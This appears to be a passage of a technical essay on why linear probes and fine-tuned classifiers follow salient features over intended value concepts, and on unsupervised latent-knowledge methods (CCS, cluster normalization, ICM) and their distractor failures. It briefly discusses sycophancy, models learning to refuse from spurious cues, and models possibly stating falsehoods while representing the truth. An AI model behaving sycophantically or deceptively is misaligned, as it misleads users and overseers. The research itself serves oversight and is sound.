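Language and leetspeak, a style of spelling that replaces letters with digits, are among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI are among the weakest. In one contest, the training passages were either emotional and false or flat and accurate. The researcher tested the classifier on a flatly worded passage claiming that clockwork engines installed beneath the Atlantic in 1812 cause the tides. The classifier grouped this passage with the flat and accurate ones by a margin of 5.6 nats, although every sentence in it was false.

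The amount of lying in the text is at most a small part of why lying loses probe contests. A lie may occupy one sentence while leetspeak alters nearly every word, so lying has less effect on the average. But when the researcher made the losing features more intense, for example by filling a passage with dramatic lies, the probes moved by only 0.22 nats on average, and the winner changed in one of 663 contests. Fine-tuned models moved by about 3.7 nats, enough to reverse many close contests but not the clear ones.

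Choosing another layer doesn't solve the problem either. Language loses much of its strength in the middle layers, where argumentative structure (whether a passage argues for a position) becomes one of the strongest concepts. Harmfulness and refusal also shift there. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference are among the weakest concepts at every layer.

The list doesn't include "ethical" as a feature, but it does include harmfulness, lying and sycophancy, which are close to what designers of a value probe care about. Their low ranks suggest that a value concept would usually lose to a rival based on tone or format. This is less clear for the rivals that are hardest to separate from ethics. One of them, social acceptability, isn't in the list and may be about as weak as harmfulness, since both depend on what a passage means.

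Fine-tuning is unreliable when two features are similar in strength. In such cases, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every passage and so used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. If ethics and acceptability are nearly equal in strength, a designer might see one run produce a model that uses ethics and wrongly conclude that the training method reliably selects it.

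### Why a probe follows the longer vector

For probes, a short calculation explains much of the ranking. Suppose that the activation for a case is a fixed baseline plus half a vector for each concept, with a plus sign if the concept applies and a minus sign if it doesn't. Let **u** be the vector for "sounds socially acceptable" and **v** the vector for "ethical". Leaving out the baseline, the wallet and the mockery from the first section's four cases are at

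wallet: ½(**u** + **v**)  mockery: −½(**u** + **v**)

The simplest probe takes the "yes" average minus the "no" average as its direction, as in the work on harmfulness and refusal. With only these two kinds of case in the training set, the direction is **w** = **u** + **v**, and the boundary between yes and no passes through the baseline. The courteous salesman, who sounds acceptable but acts unethically, is at ½(**u** − **v**). His score is

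**w** · ½(**u** − **v**) = ½(|**u**|² − **u**·**v** + **v**·**u** − |**v**|²) = ½(|**u**|² − |**v**|²)

The middle terms cancel, so the angle between the vectors doesn't affect the score. If **u** is longer than **v**, the score is positive and the probe classifies the salesman as ethical. For example, if the lengths are 3 and 1, the salesman scores ½(9 − 1) = 4, and the clerk who exposes the fraud, at ½(−**u** + **v**), scores −4. The probe misclassifies both, even though it contains the full ethics vector.

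The formula is also a difference in feature strengths, with *s* = ½|**u**|² for one concept and ½|**v**|² for the other. In this model, a concept's strength for a probe depends only on its salience, or how far it moves the activations. In the measurements, the random string, text in capitals and leetspeak all had roughly the probe strength predicted by their effect on the average activation. Salience also helps explain why probes trained without any labels can end up detecting prominent features instead of the intended concept.

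Real probes follow the formula only approximately. Averaging over tokens discards information about where in the passage a concept appears, and concepts don't always combine by simple addition. A trained probe may also give less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, so the result depends on a vector's length relative to this noise.

The calculation predicts the results of fine-tuning less well, which changes the activations themselves. Fine-tuned models responded to planted marks far more strongly than the marks' effect on the average activation would suggest. Across the 37 features, strength for probes and strength for fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order. The size of a feature's effect on activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, predicted its strength for fine-tuning better, with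 a rank correlation of 0.85.

In fine-tuning, which concept won also sometimes depended on how the features were paired. A model trained on confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones followed mood. When the researcher paired confidence with sadness and hedging with happiness, the model followed confidence. Sycophancy and hedging showed a similar reversal. This can't happen in the two-vector model, because replacing **v** with −**v** leaves both lengths the same. In the study, it occurred almost exclusively in fine-tuning, and the cause is unknown. A designer who measures which concept wins in one pairing therefore can't assume that the same one wins when the correlation reverses.

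### Adding a few conflict cases

The researcher next added counterexamples, which are conflict cases labeled according to the weaker feature. For both probes and fine-tuning, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the training set. This helps designers, who usually have plenty of agreement cases but must work to write conflict cases, because a modest number of counterexamples seems to remain effective even among many agreement cases.

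The result makes more sense for a probe trained on the loss from the first section than for one that only compares averages, because one counterexample among a thousand examples hardly moves an average. Once the trained probe classifies the agreement cases correctly and confidently, they add almost nothing to the loss, so a hundred more make little difference. A misclassified counterexample keeps adding to the loss until the weights change.

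The proportion can matter in other cases, such as a habit of Tülu 3, a chat model with openly available training data. It tends to write "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part maths problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces the habit to a batch of training examples that contained the phrase. Models that saw the same kind of problem without the phrase never used it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining. Mixing examples with and without the phrase changed how often it appeared, as if the model had learned a probability of including it. This is probably because nothing in the problems indicated which answers would have the phrase, so the model could do no better than reproduce the overall rate. Counterexamples differ because the intended concept explains all their labels. But if labellers contradict one another on similar conflict cases, the model may behave more like Tülu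 and give each answer some of the time.

### Training on three cells and testing the fourth

A harder test is whether training on one kind of conflict case teaches a classifier to handle the opposite kind. The researcher trained on both agreement cells and one entire conflict cell, labelled by the weaker feature, and held out the other conflict cell. Across the 663 pairs, adding the conflict cell moved nearly every classifier 10 to 20 nats towards the weaker feature. The classifier then got the held-out cell right in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, or odds of more than 300,000 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature. The failures were mostly among safety-related behaviours such as lying. The added conflict cell had almost no effect when the competing feature was leetspeak or a similar change to the whole text.

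The two-vector example shows that the outcome can depend on the type of classifier. Suppose the designer adds salesman cases with the label "no" and holds out the clerk. Each kind of case occurs equally often. The vectors are again at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1. Each position in the table lists the amount along **u**, then the amount along **v**. A positive score means "ethical".

| Case | Position | Correct answer | Averages, two cells | Averages, three cells | Maximum margin, three cells |
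|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | (1.5, 0.5) | yes | 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mockery | (−1.5, −0.5) | no | −5 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| Salesman | (1.5, −0.5) | no | 4 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Clerk (always held out) | (−1.5, 0.5) | yes | −4 | −2.9 | 0.5 |

The "yes" examples are all wallets, with an average of (1.5, 0.5). The "no" examples are now half mockeries and half salesmen, with an average of (0, −0.5). Subtracting gives a probe direction of (1.5, 1). Adding the salesmen removes only half of the acceptability vector, which has length 3, and the remaining 1.5 is still larger than the other vector's length of 1. The boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, (0.75, 0). The clerk is 2.25 below it along **u** and 0.5 above it along **v**, so her score is 1.5 × (−2.25) + 1 × 0.5, or about −2.9. The probe therefore misclassifies her, and it also misclassifies the salesman, although he was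 in its training set.

A maximum-margin classifier instead chooses the boundary with the greatest distance to the nearest training examples on either side, regardless of how many examples lie further away. The closest pair with opposite labels is the wallet and the salesman. They are equally acceptable and differ only in ethics, so the widest gap between the classes runs exactly along **v**. The classifier therefore gives acceptability no weight and classifies the clerk correctly.

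An ordinary logistic probe with a strong penalty on large weights behaves much like the comparison of averages. With little or no penalty and long training, it approaches the maximum-margin solution, provided that a linear boundary can separate the examples. A heavily penalized probe may therefore make little use of good conflict cases. With only the two agreement cells, though, the maximum-margin direction is also **u** + **v**, so changing the classifier does not remove the need for the third cell.

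A classifier that recovers **v** can still misclassify the clerk, because concepts that are close in meaning probably don't have vectors at right angles. When **u** and **v** point partly the same way, the maximum-margin classifier still uses **v**, but the clerk's score becomes ½|**v**|² − **u**·**v**. If **u** has length 3 and **v** has length 1, this score is negative once the cosine between them exceeds one sixth. A high score along **v** then partly reflects acceptability, which the clerk lacks. Training on cases like hers as well as the salesman's fixes this in the two-vector model, so a designer should collect conflict cases in both directions where possible.

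Training time may matter too. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on three combinations of size and colour, such as large red circles, and then asked for the fourth, small blue circles. The models learned a concept faster when changing it altered the image more. At first they produced something like a combination they had already seen, and which one depended on the relative strength of the two concepts' effects on the image. Later in training, the outputs shifted quite suddenly towards small blue circles, and this happened later when one concept's effect was much stronger than the other's. Even before the shift, adjusting a model's internal representations could produce the right image. Some failures on an unseen combination might similarly disappear with longer training, but these were toy image models and nobody has shown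 this for value concepts.

### Naming the intended feature

A designer can also tell the model which feature is meant. In another experiment, the researcher put an instruction before each passage, such as to classify it by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. This resembles inoculation prompting, which names an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards.

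Naming a feature in the instruction usually moved fine-tuned models towards it, including in most cases where that feature had been losing, but moved them away from some of the strongest features. Probes barely moved, even though the model read the instruction before the passage. The instruction changed the model's answer but hardly changed its activations on the passage, which are the only activations that a probe averaged over the passage uses.

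This bears on Ngo's suggestion that an English description could be enough to point to a concept a model already has. A description does help in fine-tuning, but the features in this experiment have fairly clear definitions, and value words are more open to interpretation. A model told to judge whether a reply is "ethical" may use the word as people commonly do, which often means calling a reply ethical because it sounds acceptable. A fuller instruction could add that a reply may be ethical even if most people would find it rude. Tests on conflict cases are needed to show whether that is enough to separate the two concepts.

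### Larger models, reward models and preference training

In a comparison on 100 of the pairs, the ranking for probes was almost the same in four other models from three developers, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. The order therefore seems to reflect something common to language models of this kind rather than something specific to Qwen3-1.7B.

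In Qwen3.6-27B, a model about sixteen times larger, fine-tuning picked up all the safety-related features more strongly. Harmfulness gained a lot and the others gained less, so lying and sycophancy remained weak. Probes improved less than fine-tuning did. Naming the feature worked well for all of them, including lying. If the trend continues in the much larger models now deployed, fine-tuning may pick up harmfulness more readily than these results suggest, but two model sizes are little basis for extrapolating.

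In an earlier round with 21 features, the researcher also tried the training methods developers use to shape a chat model's behaviour. A reward model was trained on preferences in which the better answers also had a particular style. It followed the same ranking of features as the classifiers, and came to reward the style features that had won in the classification tests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, favoured the same feature as ordinary fine-tuning when one of the two competing features was clearly stronger.

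When the researcher trained models to behave differently on two kinds of text, for instance cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other, the behaviour tended to follow the feature that had won the classification contest. The researcher measured this on a scale from −1 (the behaviour always follows the other feature) to +1 (it always follows the winner). The score was 0.83 for refusing requests, 0.60 for being cautious and 0.56 for disclosing information. A model could therefore learn to refuse when it sees a prominent cue that merely accompanied the harmful requests in its training data. Preference data contain many such cues, and *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* suggests that the same problem contributes to sycophancy and to chat models' preference for long answers.

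Reinforcement learning may behave differently, because the model generates its own examples and a trait can spread only if the model already shows it in some responses. The feature-strength study left this for later work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, which could show whether salient rival concepts gain the same advantage in reinforcement learning.

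Competition among more than two concepts is also poorly understood. When the researcher extended the experiment to six correlated features, probes and fine-tuned models agreed less on which feature won, and the result depended partly on the layer that the probe used. This matters for value concepts, which may have five or more close rivals. A strength score from pairwise contests can show a designer that the intended concept is likely to lose to a particular rival, but it may not predict which of several rivals will win.

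## Searching for a concept by logical consistency

The methods so far start from labels, so they inherit any ambiguity in the labels. An unsupervised search uses no labels, only a logical property that the intended concept should have. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this for truth. A clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers, so a model that represents what is true should treat "yes" and "no" as opposites. The researchers wanted to avoid labels because people can't correctly label questions they can't answer, and a model trained on human ratings may learn to say what looks true to the raters.

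### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from contrast pairs, each of which is the same question completed with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations at the last token of each.

The two texts differ most obviously in their final word, so a search for opposites would find that word first. Normalization is meant to prevent this. The researcher averages the activations over all the "Yes" texts and subtracts this average from each text's activations, then does the same for the "No" texts. Both groups then have an average of zero, so the final word alone no longer separates them.

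A linear probe then turns each normalized activation into a probability that the text is true. Let *p*⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training adds up two losses over all the questions:

consistency loss = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, so there is also a confidence loss, which is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Answering 0.5 twice gives a total loss of 0.25 per question, while answering 1 and 0 gives a loss of zero. To answer a question after training, the probe averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and says yes if the result is above 0.5. Different random starting weights can produce different probes, so Burns and colleagues trained ten times and kept the probe with the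 lowest loss.

The last step is to choose the sign. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss as one that outputs 0.1 and 0.9, so training doesn't determine whether a high number means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways on the test set and reported the higher accuracy, which uses only one bit of information from the labels.

They also suggested a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. Whichever group the probe puts this joint claim in is the "false" group. This works in principle if the model can evaluate joint claims, but it wouldn't help to choose between truth and somebody's opinion, because a person who accepts only one of two statements also rejects the claim that both are true.

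### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, topic classification and questions about short passages. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across the other five. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after a correction for models that favour one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

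The probes also transferred between tasks. One trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it must have learned more than a quirk of those reviews. In another test, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, such as that telescopes work by "eye beams". The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues found similar behaviour when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, even though the result looks like a model giving false answers while still representing the truth. They did not test CCS on a model that was lying deliberately.

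### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues showed that the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to track the truth in particular. Suppose a model represents both the true answers to four questions and the answers of a character named Alice. One probe's outputs track the truth and another's track Alice's answers, and both probes output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Question | Truth | Alice | Truth probe (*p*⁺, *p*⁻) | Alice probe (*p*⁺, *p*⁻) | Loss of each probe |
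|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | 0 | 1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Is Venus hotter than Mercury? | 1 | 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Do spiders have six legs? | 0 | 0 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |

In every row, the two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. The smaller probability is 0.1, so the confidence loss is 0.01. Both probes have a total loss of 0.04, although the Alice probe gets two of the four questions wrong. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and a probe that gives any of these sets of answers with the same confidence also has a loss of 0.04.

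Theorem 1 states this for any number of questions. For any rule that assigns yes or no to each question, however arbitrary, there is a probe whose loss is exactly zero, the lowest possible value. When the rule gives yes, the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text, and when the rule gives no, it outputs the reverse.

Theorem 2 covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1 and whose two probabilities rarely add up to exactly 1. Given any trained probe and any rule, one can build a new probe by replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value on the questions where the probe and the rule disagree. The new probe follows the rule everywhere and has the same loss as the old one. For example, if the old probe gives 0.8 and 0.3, the new one gives 0.2 and 0.7. The sums are 1.1 and 0.9, so both miss 1 by 0.1 and both have a consistency loss of 0.01.

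The confidence loss needs a small correction for this to hold. The original version rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so the loss would be 0.09 for the old pair and 0.04 for the new one. Farquhar and colleagues instead used the minimum of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which makes the loss 0.04 for both. They argued that there was no reason to want the original bias towards low probabilities, and they used the corrected loss in their experiments.

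### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems show that other probes with an equally low loss exist, but not that these probes can be linear or that training will find them. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation vector, usually thousands. When there are far fewer contrast pairs than weights, as is often the case, it can fit almost any assignment of answers to the training questions by using accidental differences between the questions. But a probe fitted to an arbitrary assignment would be useless on new questions, whereas the probes in the original experiments worked on new questions and even on new tasks. Training therefore seems to favour features that the model represents systematically. These include truth, but may also include Alice's opinion. The theorems don't establish which one training selects, but they refute the argument that it must be truth because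 truth is consistent.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested what each of the two losses contributes by training probes on Llama 2 with the other removed. On film reviews, the probes reached 87% accuracy with both losses, 81% with the confidence loss alone, and 60% with the consistency loss alone. The consistency loss, which expresses the logic of truth, was therefore the less important of the two.

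A probe can satisfy the consistency loss by pointing in a direction along which the activations hardly vary, because every probability is then close to 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probabilities away from 0.5. For weights of a given length, this is easiest in a direction along which the activations vary widely. The confidence loss therefore favours salient concepts, much as a probe trained with labels favours concepts with longer vectors.

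If salience mostly explains CCS's results, a method that ignores consistency should do about as well. Burns and colleagues had already tested such a method. They subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair and used the first component from a principal component analysis (PCA) of these differences. This reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues compared individual answers and found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. This agreement is only modest evidence that salience explains the results, since two methods that both detect truth would also tend to fail on the same hard questions. The experiments with a missing loss are more direct evidence.

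### Planting a rival concept

Farquhar and colleagues next tested whether a more salient feature could displace the intended one. They used three models, the largest being Chinchilla (70 billion parameters). For each prompt, they trained CCS probes from 50 random starts and compared them with PCA, *k*-means (which sorts activations into two clusters) and a probe trained on labels.

The first experiment used film reviews, each followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately on the unmodified prompts. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). PCA, *k*-means and a substantial share of the CCS probes instead detected which word was present, with 100% accuracy.

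To learn this, a CCS probe has to detect a combination, namely "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", which logicians call an exclusive or. A probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high loss, because both texts in a pair end with the same word and would get the same probability. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves the combination in place. Removing all such combinations would also remove truth, which has the same form in this setup. The completed text is true if it says "positive" of a positive review or "negative" of a negative one.

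A linear probe can detect a combination of features only if the model represents that combination along its own direction. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, claimed that models commonly do this for pairs of features, even when the combination has no obvious use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) describes experiments that were intended to refute this claim but ended up supporting it. CCS may therefore find planted features more easily than one would expect from the theorems alone.

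Real data seldom contain anything as artificial as "Banana", so the second experiment used a person's opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her opinion, chosen at random, on whether the review was positive or negative. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion, and the review had little effect on their predictions.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that this result has a simpler explanation than the model's representation of Alice's beliefs replacing the truth. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer. A probe that only checks whether the two words match would give the same results without representing anything about Alice. The experiment therefore shows that a rival concept can displace the intended one, but not that the rival represents a belief.

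The third experiment removed this ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. On these texts, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. PCA and *k*-means mostly gave the right answer.

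Word matching can't explain that result, but other readings are possible. The last line of the prompt attributed the answer to Alice, in the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If Alice avoids the right answer, then a line in which she gives the wrong one accurately describes what she says. A probe that follows Alice might therefore detect whether the line is accurate, or whether it is the likely continuation. All three readings are close alternatives to "the text is about a company", and this experiment's data don't distinguish between them.

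All three changes had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, which developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. With this model, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes consistently followed it, and her anti-capitalism had no visible effect on accuracy. Fine-tuning may have made the answer to the user's question more salient than the planted features, though this is a guess based on one model. The probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the intended concept was still present in the activations. On T5-11B, the same model without that fine-tuning, this probe could classify topics even where all the unsupervised methods were at chance.

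### Rivals that nobody planted

Schouten and Bloem found a rival concept in a standard dataset, COPA. In the experiments above, the researchers made the rivals salient on purpose, so those results may prove little about ordinary data. The task in COPA is to choose which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. For example, the third event might be a host serving dinner, and the two possible effects might be that the guests go hungry or that they are gracious.

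Instead of starting from random weights, Schouten and Bloem calculated the best directions exactly. For each direction **v** of length 1, they multiplied the scores of the two normalized activations in each pair and added up the products:

*S*(**v**) = Σ (**v** · **x**⁺)(**v** · **x**⁻)

If the two texts in each pair lie far apart on opposite sides of zero, the products are negative and so is *S*. Finding the directions with the lowest *S* is an eigenvalue problem, which is standard in linear algebra and gives a ranked list of directions rather than a single probe.

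One direction had a much higher *S* than the others on Amazon reviews, while two stood out on COPA. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the COPA examples with the most extreme scores, the top direction seemed to track whether the proposed answer described something bad or something good, such as hungry guests or gracious ones. The second direction gave the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 30 CCS probes. The interpretation of the top direction is based on few examples, but it explains why CCS usually failed on this dataset. If several directions have a similar *S*, the contrast pairs probably vary in more than one concept, and designers can inspect each direction to see what it tracks.

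The wording of a prompt can also change which feature is prominent. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One was plain, one told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths, and one attributed these instructions to a Professor Smith. With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor on the plain prompt and better on the other two, especially for PCA and *k*-means. The differences were less systematic in the other models.

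Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting what a model knows shouldn't depend on such details of the prompt. This is a little too strong, because Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model is actively evaluating whether the text is true, and an instruction to be careful might cause it to do so. But this defence doesn't help a designer who has no labels, because they can't tell which prompt had that effect. Later work, including cluster normalization, tries to reduce the influence of prominent distractors before the search begins.

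### From truth to values

Judgements of ethics, approval and persona can each be as consistent as judgements of truth, so the loss can't separate them either. Ethics and social acceptability disagree about the clerk and the salesman in the first section. But a probe that follows either concept with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a total loss of 0.04 on that section's four cases, the same as the truth probe and the Alice probe.

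The confidence loss may even favour the wrong concept. On hard moral questions, a model might reasonably give uncertain answers about what is right but confident answers about what people would approve of. Suppose that on a dilemma an ethics probe outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for the two opposite answers, and an approval probe outputs 0.95 and 0.05. Both are perfectly consistent, but the ethics probe has a confidence loss of 0.16 and the approval probe one of 0.0025. Larger weights would make both probes more confident and reduce the gap, but for weights of the same length, the concept with the clearer answers has the lower loss. The loss assumes that every question has a definite answer, which is a safer assumption for plain facts than for moral questions such as euthanasia.

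In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) ran the closest test on value-laden statements. They wrote matched pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They completed each statement with "Yes" and with "No", trained CCS probes on the results, and checked in 16 models whether the probes separated harmful statements from safe ones.

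Sadiekh and colleagues also measured contradiction, using an index that is high when a probe accepts both the safe and the harmful statement or rejects both. The index multiplies the probability for "Yes" after the safe statement by the probability for "Yes" after the harmful one, does the same for "No", and adds the two products. In some pairs, the safe statement was the harmful one with "not" added, so as a control they replaced "not" with a meaningless string. Scores got worse in the models that had represented the two sides coherently, which suggests that the probes for those models responded to the meaning of "not" rather than only to the extra word.

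However, the result doesn't show which concept the probes found. The statement that women are too emotional to lead is false, harmful and socially unacceptable, and a typical assistant would reject it. Sorting this pair by truth, ethics, approval or persona therefore gives the same answer. The contradiction index can't separate these concepts either, because a probe that consistently tracks approval would score as well as one that consistently tracks harm.

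A designer is also less likely to notice a mistake with values than with truth. Farquhar and colleagues knew that their probes had tracked Alice's opinion because they had planted it and had the correct answers to compare it with. A designer without trusted answers to moral questions could mistake a probe for approval for a probe for ethics, because it would give the right answer in every case where the two agree. One obvious case, such as the returned wallet, is enough to fix the probe's sign, but it can't show which of the two the probe has found, because they agree in that case.

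## Adding coherence, ensembles and easy labels to unsupervised search

CCS tends to find the most salient concept that remains after normalization, whether or not it is the one the designer wants. Three responses are to remove salient distractors before the search, to require more of the answers than logical consistency, and to add labels from an easier task.

### Cluster normalization

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) extend the normalization step to remove more than the final "Yes" or "No". They average the two activations in each contrast pair, cluster pairs with similar averages, and normalize each cluster separately. They then train CCS or PCA as usual.

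Averaging the two texts in each pair protects the intended concept from being removed. In the film-review experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", one text in each pair is true and the other is false, so truth largely cancels out of the average. The planted word is in both texts, so it remains, and the clusters form around it. Every text in the "Banana" cluster ends in "Banana", so within that cluster the combination of that word with "positive" or "negative" depends only on the sentiment word, and subtracting the cluster's averages removes it.

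The four cases from the first section show what this could do for a value concept. Suppose each contrast pair asks whether an act is ethical, and the answer word contributes 10 to the "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation, social acceptability contributes 3 and ethics contributes 1. The contributions from social acceptability and ethics are negative when that concept's answer is no. The table lists the contributions in that order, with all four cases equally common and the pairs clustered by how acceptable the act sounds.

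| Case | Difference | After ordinary normalization | After cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | (10, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Salesman | (10, 3, −1) | (0, 3, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Mockery | (10, −3, −1) | (0, −3, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Clerk | (10, −3, 1) | (0, −3, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Ordinary normalization leaves acceptability as the largest difference, while cluster normalization leaves only ethics. But cluster normalization isolates ethics only because the data include the clerk and salesman cases. With only the wallet and mockery cases, each cluster would contain one kind of case, so subtracting its average would leave (0, 0, 0) and remove ethics along with acceptability. Cluster normalization therefore needs conflict cases, though they don't have to be labeled. In the film-review experiment, the researchers assigned the planted words at random, so about half the pairs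 were conflict cases.

The clusters could also form around the wrong concept. Both texts in a pair describe the act, so the average may contain information about whether the act is ethical as well as whether it sounds acceptable. If the pairs cluster by ethics, normalization removes ethics and leaves acceptability. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about the intended concept. They say this seems to hold in practice but may need further study.

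### Which distractors cluster normalization removes

Cluster normalization worked well against planted words. On the language model Mistral-7B, it raised average accuracy from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for PCA. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. When the prompt instead gave Alice's opinion of the review, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA only went from 68% to 69%. Results on five other models were broadly similar, except that the method made the probes worse on Phi-2 when the prompt stated Alice's opinion.

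Laurito and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Alice avoids the word "company", but none of their CCS probes for Mistral-7B tracked her opinion. When the model was asked directly, its accuracy on texts about companies still fell from 96% to 39%. They suspect that Mistral-7B is too small to represent her implied opinion as saliently as Chinchilla did. If so, larger models may contain more concepts of this kind that a search could mistake for the intended one.

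Cluster normalization made almost no difference when the wording of the prompt changed the quality of the answers. On a set of true and false claims, PCA was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate when the prompt attributed careful answers to a professor, with or without clustering. The clusters had no distractor to isolate, and each prompt seems to have led the model to represent a somewhat different notion of a true answer. Laurito and colleagues say that their method can't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it attributes to a character. This limit matters for values because "what the assistant would call ethical" and "what most people would call ethical" also differ in whose judgment they describe.

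### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. ICM starts with a base model and a collection of claims, each followed by a phrase such as "I think this claim is". It searches for a set of "True" and "False" labels that fit together according to the model's predictions, then fine-tunes the model on them.

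The score for a set of labels *D* is

*U*(*D*) = α·*M*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

The first term, mutual predictability, is the sum of log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples). For each example, the researchers put the other examples and their labels in the prompt and read off the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. The sum is high when each label is easy to guess from the rest. The second term, *I*, counts contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same maths problem correct. α, initially 50, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

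Mutual predictability alone has a trivial solution in which every example gets the same label, because a model shown only "True" labels will confidently predict another "True". The penalty for contradictions rules this out. Without the penalty, the search almost always reached this solution when the task was to compare two responses, but rarely did on TruthfulQA.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Each claim contradicts its reverse, so only 4 of the 16 possible labellings are consistent. Two of these favour honesty and cheating, or lying and correct code, and the model predicts such mixtures poorly. Of the remaining two, the labelling that favours honesty and correct code scores higher, because the model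 already associates "harmless" with them. ICM can therefore determine which label means "true", which CCS does not. But the highest-scoring labels also fit "people approve of this" and "an assistant would say this", so the example doesn't distinguish harmlessness from those concepts.

Checking every labelling is impossible for a dataset of realistic size, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
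2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions by trying the consistent alternatives and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U* by an amount *d*, keep it anyway with probability e^(−*d*/*T*).

The temperature *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search proceeds. At first, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted, but by the thousandth step the chance is about 2%. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape from poor sets of labels. When Wen and colleagues started the search with eight wrong labels, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. The search can also revisit old labels, and it needed two to four steps per example on average.

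### Benchmark results and the sun poems

The next table gives the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources, with CCS probes for comparison. The tasks are judging solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

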